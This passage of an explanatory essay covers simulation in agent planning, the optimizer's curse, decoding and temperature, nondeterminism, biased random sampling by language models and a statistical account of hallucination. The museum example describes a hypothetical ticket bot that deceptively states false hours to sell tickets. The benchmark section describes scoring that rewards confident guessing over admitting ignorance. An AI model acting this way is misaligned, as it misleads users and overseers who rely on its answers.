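More rollouts reduce sampling error but don't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the car reaches the airport on time on 55% of mornings by the bridge and 60% by the tunnel. The simulator is right about the tunnel but omits some roadworks and gives the bridge 65%. With 100 rollouts for each route, the agent wrongly prefers the bridge about 77% of the time. With 2,000, it does so about 99.9% of the time, and the narrower margin of error can make the choice look more reliable. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it only bounds how far the average is likely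 to be from the simulator's mean, which may differ from the real success rate.

An imperfect simulator also changes how long an agent should keep sampling. Vul and colleagues assume exact samples from the right distribution, but point out that a flawed model of the world makes each sample less useful, which strengthens the case for stopping early.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate that option's value, even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose two options are both worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Three of the four equally likely pairs of estimates contain a 12, so on average the agent expects 11 and gets 10.

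*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency to overestimate the value of the chosen option. When an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option. If estimates are right on average, the chosen option's estimate must therefore average at least the best option's true value, which no option exceeds. The average overestimate grows with the number of options. For options of equal value with normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to figures reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

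Rollouts produce estimates of this kind. If an agent compares ten moves that all win half the time, using 25 rollouts for each, each estimated win rate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 65% on average, but the move it belongs to will still win 50% of its games. With 2,500 rollouts for each move, the highest estimate falls to about 51.5% on average. But if the simulator misjudges each move by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, an overestimate of about 15 points will remain however many rollouts the agent runs.

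The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper had put the overestimate at 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate nearly vanishes. Errors that the estimates share also cause less overestimation. If both estimates in the example above are always high together or low together, the average expectation is 10, which is correct. A program can get some of this benefit by testing every option against the same random draws.

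When the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But an inflated estimate does harm when the agent compares it with an option whose value it knows. For example, if handing the task to a person succeeds 60% of the time, an agent that believes its inflated estimate of 65% will keep the task and succeed only half the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior expectation. If past moves won 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between moves, and the estimates have noise of the same size, the agent should shift each estimate halfway towards 50%. A measured 65% then becomes 57.5%, and the agent hands the task over. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. In a situation that the agent's designers did not foresee, there may be no record of similar options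 to take them from.

### Language models as simulators

An agent that books flights on a website can't experiment on a copy of the site, and some of its clicks, such as confirming a payment, are hard to undo. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to predict how a site would respond. A *world model* is any system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the common pattern for short-range planning, in which the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best.

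WMA, one system in the survey, describes what would change on the page instead of writing out the whole page. It performed about as well as agents that use tree search, at a much lower cost. Another system, WebDreamer, prompts an existing language model to imagine each result. It works less well the further ahead it looks, as one would expect when each prediction builds on the last. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and mistakes never cancel out, a chain of ten is right about 35% of the time.

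Planning by simulation depends heavily on the quality of the predictions. According to *WebSynthesis* (2025), WebDreamer and WMA have limited reliability for planning during a live task because they rely so much on the realism of their simulators. *WebSynthesis* uses its own simulator to generate practice material for agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a systematic test in which ordinary language models proved unreliable as simulators of text-based games. Training improves simulators. *RLVR-World* (2025) compared simulators trained to imitate recorded examples with simulators given further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good predictions. The web agents built on them all used DeepSeek-V3 to propose actions and score the imagined results, so any difference came from the simulator. Agents performed significantly better with the simulators trained by reinforcement learning.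 *WebWorld* (2026) uses more data instead, training its simulator on over a million recorded interactions with real websites.

A language model asked to predict the result of a click will describe a page even if its training data did not include the site. Repeated runs show how much the model's predictions vary, not how much the website's behavior does. If the model wrongly associates a "cancel" button with an automatic refund, hundreds of rollouts may well all predict the refund.

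A more modest use of simulation is to block bad actions. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge model reads each simulated result and gives a confidence score with a reason. If every candidate action scores low, the agent does not act, but receives the reasons and proposes new candidates. This is an easier task for the simulator, since it has to expose bad actions but not rank good ones.

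If imagining a click takes as long as clicking, then by Vul and colleagues' reasoning an agent gains little from simulating clicks it can easily reverse. Simulation is more likely to be worth the time before the payment page, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

### Whether agents make good use of foresight

Even a perfect simulator helps only if the agent knows when to use it and what to do with the result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from the simulator's quality by using an exact copy of the environment as the simulator, so its predictions were correct. Nine models that process both images and text were given tasks in crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes onto targets.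 In one condition the agents had no simulator, and in another they could choose at each turn whether to act or simulate.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Share of tasks in which it simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | over 99% |
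| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to correct predictions. Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated in nearly every task, declined the most. GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on the frozen lake and 8 in Sokoban, two games in which a single wrong step can lose the game. But the samples are small. The published rates are multiples of 1/64, so each game probably had 64 puzzles, and the gains amount to about eight puzzles on the frozen lake and five in Sokoban.

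When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before every action, average success fell on all four tasks. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because in the published procedure a simulated step uses up a turn just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates often has fewer turns left to act. Success was also lower in tasks with more calls to the simulator, but hard tasks probably prompt more calls, so this doesn't show that the calls lowered success. The models are also old by now. Only the two from the GPT-5 family improved on average, and newer models may do better still.

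Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the cases in which simulation hurt performance. In the agent tasks, the common failures were repeating the same actions in a loop and replanning endlessly. In a companion test, agents answered questions about images with a video generator as the simulator. They tended to settle on one answer and then request a simulation to confirm it. If that answer was wrong and the request was vague, the generator could produce a plausible picture that fitted the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent simulate several rival hypotheses and keep the one whose predictions best match what it has observed.

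## How a language model turns probabilities into an output

Thompson sampling, rollouts and penalty kicks all require a random draw from a particular distribution, which for an agent is usually over actions or possible facts. A language model usually makes a random draw each time it produces a token, but that draw is from a distribution over tokens, so it may not be the one the agent needs.

### From scores to a token

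At each step the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer chooses. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get these probabilities:

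| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across tokens, but neither changes their ranking. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a simplified customer-support agent whose next token stands for one of four actions. With their invented logits, the chance that the agent denies the customer's request rises from 0.1% at temperature 0.5 to 7.9% at temperature 2.

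Software called the decoder then selects a token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.665 selects the first token, and a number from 0.665 up to 0.910 selects the second. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Sampled text is therefore reproducible if the seed and everything else stay the same, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

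Two common settings cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, top-k with *k* = 2 keeps two tokens at every temperature. Top-p with *p* = 0.85 keeps one token at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and all three at temperature 2, because it keeps more tokens when the distribution is more spread out.

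Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text. Suppose the first token of a reply has a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B. If A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, each text that starts with A has a probability of 30%, and the text that starts with B has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding still starts with A because A is the more probable first token.

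### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature 0 the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats the setting as a request for greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same text. The AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

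The differences start with rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that the order of addition can slightly change its logits.

The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. For a single request, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence. Many people instead blame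 the chip's parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical down to the last bit.

A tiny change in the logits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a sentence that greedy decoding completes with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another. Each run then generates its later tokens from a different text. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most soon differed again. The comparison uses exact tokens, so a harmless paraphrase counts as much as a contradiction.

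Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this method instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach, but Gond and colleagues found that one request for repeatable output can slow a whole batch. With 11 requests running, output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

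Later fixes try to avoid that slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in groups of fixed size and discards any that don't match. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks tokens only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, which happened at about 19% of steps with one model and 50% with another. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues processed each prompt alone and then padded every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Their system's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the fixed-order method.

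Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model, hardware and software. An agent can still behave differently if a web page or database it reads has changed since its last run.

### Tokens, facts and actions

A token's probability can differ greatly from the model's confidence in a fact or the agent's chance of taking an action, though people often read it as one or the other.

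*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses a question about the capital of Scotland as an example. Suppose a model replies "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" with probability 0.5, "It is Edinburgh" with probability 0.4 and "It is Glasgow" with probability 0.1. The model names Edinburgh in 90% of its replies, although its first token is split evenly between "The" and "It", which looks like complete uncertainty. Measuring how strongly the model favours an answer therefore requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express it. The Feynman replies may show the same thing, because Queens is part of New York City and the split at the 103rd token need not reflect any doubt about where he was born.

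Even an answer's total probability isn't a fixed degree of belief, because it depends on the decoder's settings. If the three tokens in the table were three candidate answers, the leading answer would appear 87% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 51% of the time at temperature 2, with no new evidence. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature effectively changes the language model. The model also learns from text how to assign logits, so a mistake that is common in that text can receive a high probability.

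An agent's policy assigns probabilities to actions, and most actions take several tokens to write. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, that "move left" and "move right" share their first token. A model could give "move" a probability of 99% while either direction was still possible. The agent's software converts the finished text into an action, so the probability of moving left is the total probability of every text that the software would convert to that action. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may determine the direction before "move" appears.

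The decoder's cut-offs can also distort a policy. If the three tokens in the table were actions, top-p with p = 0.85 at temperature 1 would remove the third action, even though the policy gave it a 9% chance.

Uncertainty about facts and randomness in actions don't have to go together. A driver who is unsure whether a patrol officer is watching should still stop every time. A penalty taker who knows everything about the goalkeeper except which way he will dive may do well to choose a side by tossing a coin.

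### Asking a model to pick at random

Gu and colleagues tested whether models can follow a distribution specified in the prompt. In one prompt, they told the model to "sample a value from a uniform distribution" on a set, such as the digits 0 to 9, a list of colours or the word "yes" in several languages. In others, they requested a number from a continuous range or from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each call produced one value without access to earlier calls, and they collected 1,024 values for each distribution.

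They then measured how well the values fitted the target. For digits they used the chi-square test, which adds up (O − E)²/E over the ten digits, where O is the number of times a digit appeared and E is the expected number, here 102.4. For continuous distributions they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative frequencies of the sample and the target. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a correct sampler would miss the target by at least as much. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure. For two Qwen3 and two Gemini models on three distributions, the highest p-value was about 10⁻⁴².

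Models share some biases with people, such as a preference for 7 and 42. Other biases depend on the order of the options. When asked to pick from left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up", the third item. When the list began with up and down instead, they favoured "left" and "right", which were now third and fourth. When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they tended to make C the correct answer.

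The models often described the target distribution correctly in their reasoning. According to the reasoning summary of one Gemini-2.5-Pro run, a random number generator had produced a 3, but the model had no generator to call and its final answer was 8.

Gu and colleagues also switched off the reasoning and examined the probabilities of the first output token. OLMo3-7B-Think, a model with extra training in reasoning, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69% and two other digits less than 0.1% each. Its base version, trained only to predict text, gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. Qwen3-8B and its base version showed a similar contrast. Post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, may therefore make the bias much worse. One plausible reason is that post-training usually rewards the best answer to a question, and a request for a random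 digit has no best answer.

The base model isn't a fair sampler either. A sample of 1,024 draws from its probabilities would get a chi-square score of about 83 on average, and any score above 16.9 fails the test. The tiny p-values therefore show that a bias exists, but not that it is large. The token probabilities are better evidence of its size.

Changing the decoder's settings did not fix the bias. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and a wide range of top-p and top-k values, and the samples failed the tests at every setting. Higher temperatures brought the samples somewhat closer to the target, but at temperatures from 2.5 to 10 they still failed, and the models often didn't put their answer in the required format. Switching off reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-8B then gave 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100.

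Much of this follows from the softmax formula. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so the most likely digit stays the most likely. As the temperature rises without limit, every token in the vocabulary approaches equal probability, including those that aren't digits. Long before that point, the extra randomness disrupts the reasoning and formatting around the answer.

A more practical test had a model guard four servers, inspecting one per request. The prompt told it to select each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit it. If an attacker learns the inspection rates and targets the least-inspected server, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is that server's inspection rate. Uniform choice limits this to 75%, which is the best any patrol can guarantee because the least-inspected of four servers can be inspected at most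 25% of the time.

Gu and colleagues used 1,024 choices by each model to calculate the attacker's success rate, which was 96.6% against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash. At 99.9%, the least-guarded server received about one inspection in 1,024. An attacker who picked a server at random would succeed 75% of the time against any patrol, so the bias helps only an attacker who has studied it.

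### Why a supplied random number helps

The models did much better when the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1. Given 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.48, dropped the fraction and chose purple, which was in position 4 counting from 0. When given random numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the chi-square test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a normal distribution.

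Converting a number in this way is arithmetic with one right answer, but producing the number requires variation between calls. Every call with the same prompt starts from the same logits, apart from rounding, so the variation has to come from the decoder's draws, which happen outside the model. Ten digits are equally likely only if their logits are equal when the decoder draws the digit. If the model reasons first, the digits' probabilities have to balance out across all the chains of reasoning it might write. When Gu and colleagues asked models to make up a seed before sampling, the models favoured certain seeds, so the bias only moved to an earlier step.

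When a model can see its earlier samples, their frequencies become more accurate, but the samples also form patterns that an opponent could exploit. When the prompt listed all the earlier samples, Gemini-2.5-Pro's digits came much closer to a uniform distribution, but the model tended to avoid values it had just used, much as people do when they try to be random. When asked for 1,024 values at once, it sometimes produced a sequence that repeated every ten values.

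The random numbers should therefore come from outside the model, but they can still be biased if the generator is seeded badly. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called a standard random function without setting a seed. The environment apparently started in the same state each time, so separate calls returned the same results too often. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock worked when they did so, but Gemini-2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

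Gu and colleagues suggest giving the agent a sampler that keeps its state between calls. A security agent could then output a probability for each of the four servers, and an ordinary program would draw one and return the result. The probabilities also record the intended policy, which an engineer can compare with the agent's actual inspections.

### Loops at low temperature

A drawback of removing randomness is that an agent can get stuck repeating a failed action. If an action changes nothing, the agent faces nearly the same situation again, and greedy decoding is likely to select the same action. For example, if the logits in the table belong to three actions and a failed attempt doesn't change them, greedy decoding repeats the first action forever. At temperature 0.5, the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is 24%, and at temperature 1 it is 1.7%.

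Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding can also make text repetitive, because the decoder always picks the most likely next token. The effect varies between models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares results at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 0, Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, became significantly more repetitive, but most of the other findings held.

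A higher temperature is a crude way to break a loop because it adds randomness to every token, including those that specify a refund or a database query. Random attempts can also be risky when a task allows few mistakes. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on a bomb-defusal video game in which three mistakes end the mission. A simple program that counts repeated actions could instead interrupt the agent only when it is stuck.

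### Temperature and accuracy

For questions with one right answer, temperature has little effect on average accuracy. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave small Qwen3 models problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. At each temperature above 0, each model made 1,024 attempts at every question. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was almost identical across temperatures. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Renze that reached a similar result.

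The average doesn't show differences on hard questions. If a question counts as solved when at least one attempt is right, the attempts at all temperatures together solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6. More attempts alone don't seem to explain the gain. Wu and colleagues raised the number of attempts at a single temperature to 13,312 on one set of competition problems. The extra attempts solved no further problems by valid reasoning, though some reached the right number by a lucky guess.

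Some of the differences between temperatures may still be due to chance. In one case, a model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if its true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would have about a 14% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts at 0.9.

An agent can use these rare successes only if it has a *verifier*, a check such as a test suite that distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could pick out the two successful attempts. Without a verifier, an agent that drew one of the 1,024 attempts at random would almost certainly get a wrong answer, and a majority vote would probably discard both correct ones.

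## Why language models produce plausible answers with nothing behind them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The decoder's random draws explain why the three dates differed, but not why the model gave so much probability to dates and so little to "I don't know". That must come from how developers train and select models.

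### False, ungrounded, unfaithful and deceptive

Suppose a museum's website gives its closing time as 5 p.m. The museum has stayed open until 6 since Monday, but nobody has updated the site.

Suppose a museum closes at 6 p.m. but its website says 5 p.m. A bot that reads the site and answers "5 p.m." makes a *false* statement, although its evidence supports it. A bot that can't open the site and answers "6 p.m." because many museums close then makes a true but *ungrounded* statement. This guess would pass any test that only compares answers with the facts. A bot that has the page in its prompt and summarises it as "closes at 6 p.m." is *unfaithful* to its source, even though the time is right. A ticket bot that has read "5 p.m." and answers "8 p.m." because later hours sell more tickets is *deceptive*, since its output contradicts information it holds and the falsehood serves a goal.

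One answer can fall into several of these categories. Air Canada's chatbot gave a reply that was false and unfaithful to the page it linked. Sam's login policy was false and ungrounded, but there is no sign that it was deceptive.

Faithfulness is the easiest of these properties to check, because the source is available. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, therefore see no clear statistical reason why models must misreport a document in their prompt, because a program could compare each summary with the document and discard unfaithful ones. They call such errors closed-domain hallucinations. In open-domain hallucinations, there is no such document to check against. Deception is much harder to establish, because it depends on what information the system had and why it produced the output. Kalai and Vempala mention a looser usage in which a model that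 contradicts its training data "may be said to lie", whatever the reason.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known statistical theory of hallucination comes from Kalai and Vempala's paper. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a useful suggestion after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will produce mostly falsehoods, because very few of the possible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened.

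1. Some share of the facts in future text will be missing from the training data, however large the data are.
2. The training data are enough to estimate that share. Remove one fact at random. The rest of the data lack it only if it appeared once, so the proportion of one-off facts estimates how often the next fact will be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.
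3. A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, gives statements about as much probability as natural text gives them. It therefore devotes about the same share of its output to statements that the training data lack.
4. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true statements in this group from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that share is therefore false.

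If half of all posts about lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes, even if every post it was trained on is true.

"Fact" here means something closer to "grounded in the training data" than to "true". *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, notes that a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so even an accurate report of somebody's lunch would count as a hallucination.

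### Why generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and Vempala then worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang to extend the theory to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". The preprint appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proves that for a calibrated model, generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid. The proof applies to any type of model, not just transformers.

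1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set up a classification test. Half the items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label the text valid. Otherwise label it an error.
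4. Consider an error that this classifier accepts. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generated errors as to the classifier's rate of mistakes.
5. Now consider the valid texts that the classifier rejects. Natural text gives them some total probability, and a calibrated model gives about the same total to everything below the threshold. Valid texts can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, since each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

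Together these steps give

generated error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and their total probability in natural text. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If the model assigned these texts too much or too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, so a model trained to an optimum should already include that correction.

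In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, Vempala raises the objection that a model could avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem. Such a model predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large and the bound does not imply that it makes errors.

The theorem is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a good classifier can reject "Greatings" almost every time. Its misclassification rate is close to zero, so the theorem's lower bound on spelling errors is too. The same goes for grammar and matching parentheses. But no pattern lets a classifier work out a birthday it has never seen.

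### A floor for birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only statement of that person's birthday. Suppose also that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of their questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives.

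For those people, a classifier does no better than a coin toss. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, which makes no difference because training never used the date. Suppose the classifier accepts *k* of the 365 dates as valid. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random false one with probability k/365. True and false dates each make up half the test, so the classifier is wrong half the time for any *k*. Doubling that gives a generated error rate close to 1, which is consistent with each guess having a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

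The full bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where *s* is the share of one-off facts, *N* is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the floor is 18.0%. With only a million statements it would be 7.7%, so the round figure of 20% that Kalai and colleagues give is for very large amounts of text. The floor can't be much higher than this. A program that memorised every birthday in the text and guessed uniformly for everyone else would be calibrated and would err on at most 20.1% of questions.

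That program gets the 20 million one-off birthdays right because it has memorised them. Its errors are about people who are missing from the text, and the one-off facts are only a way to estimate how many questions will be about such people.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the minimum rate at which a model makes up answers. A calibrated model learns to output the phrase about as often as it appears in the text in reply to the same kind of question. But the writers of that text used it when they lacked an answer themselves, so their use of it is a poor guide to which answers the model lacks.

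According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted relation between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data. The theory is less able to explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Authors, journals and libraries all list publications, so most titles appear many times in the data and the minimum hallucination rate for them should be low. The likely cause is a poor model, meaning one that represents certain facts badly even when the data contain them. Letter counting is a clearer example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

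Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proportion of facts that appear only once in the training text therefore sets a minimum for one kind of error but does not estimate the total.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The floor applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Post-training reduces hallucination, and it can make a model less calibrated and more likely to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it reduces hallucination less than it could because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

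Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards use, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

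Kalai and colleagues report in *Nature* how two OpenAI models did in one run of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI's post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives somewhat different figures with the same pattern.

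When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Comparing its two runs suggests that only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so it had usually been right to decline.

### What a penalty for errors changes

Now let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner therefore sets

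L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2, and at exactly 75% answering and saying "I don't know" have the same average score. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

Some national exams in India already use penalties of this kind, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose that examiners also state the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as a student would. If the penalty isn't stated, a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another, and developers will disagree about which penalty is right.

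To find out which behaviour each kind of grading would favour, they ran SimpleQA on four models in February 2026, with and without a technique for reducing hallucination. With the technique, the model answers each question twice and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise, it abstains. Each arrow in the table runs from the score without the technique to the score with it, and a perfect score is 1.

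| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score, "no penalty" stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rubric, the technique cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the technique improved every score.

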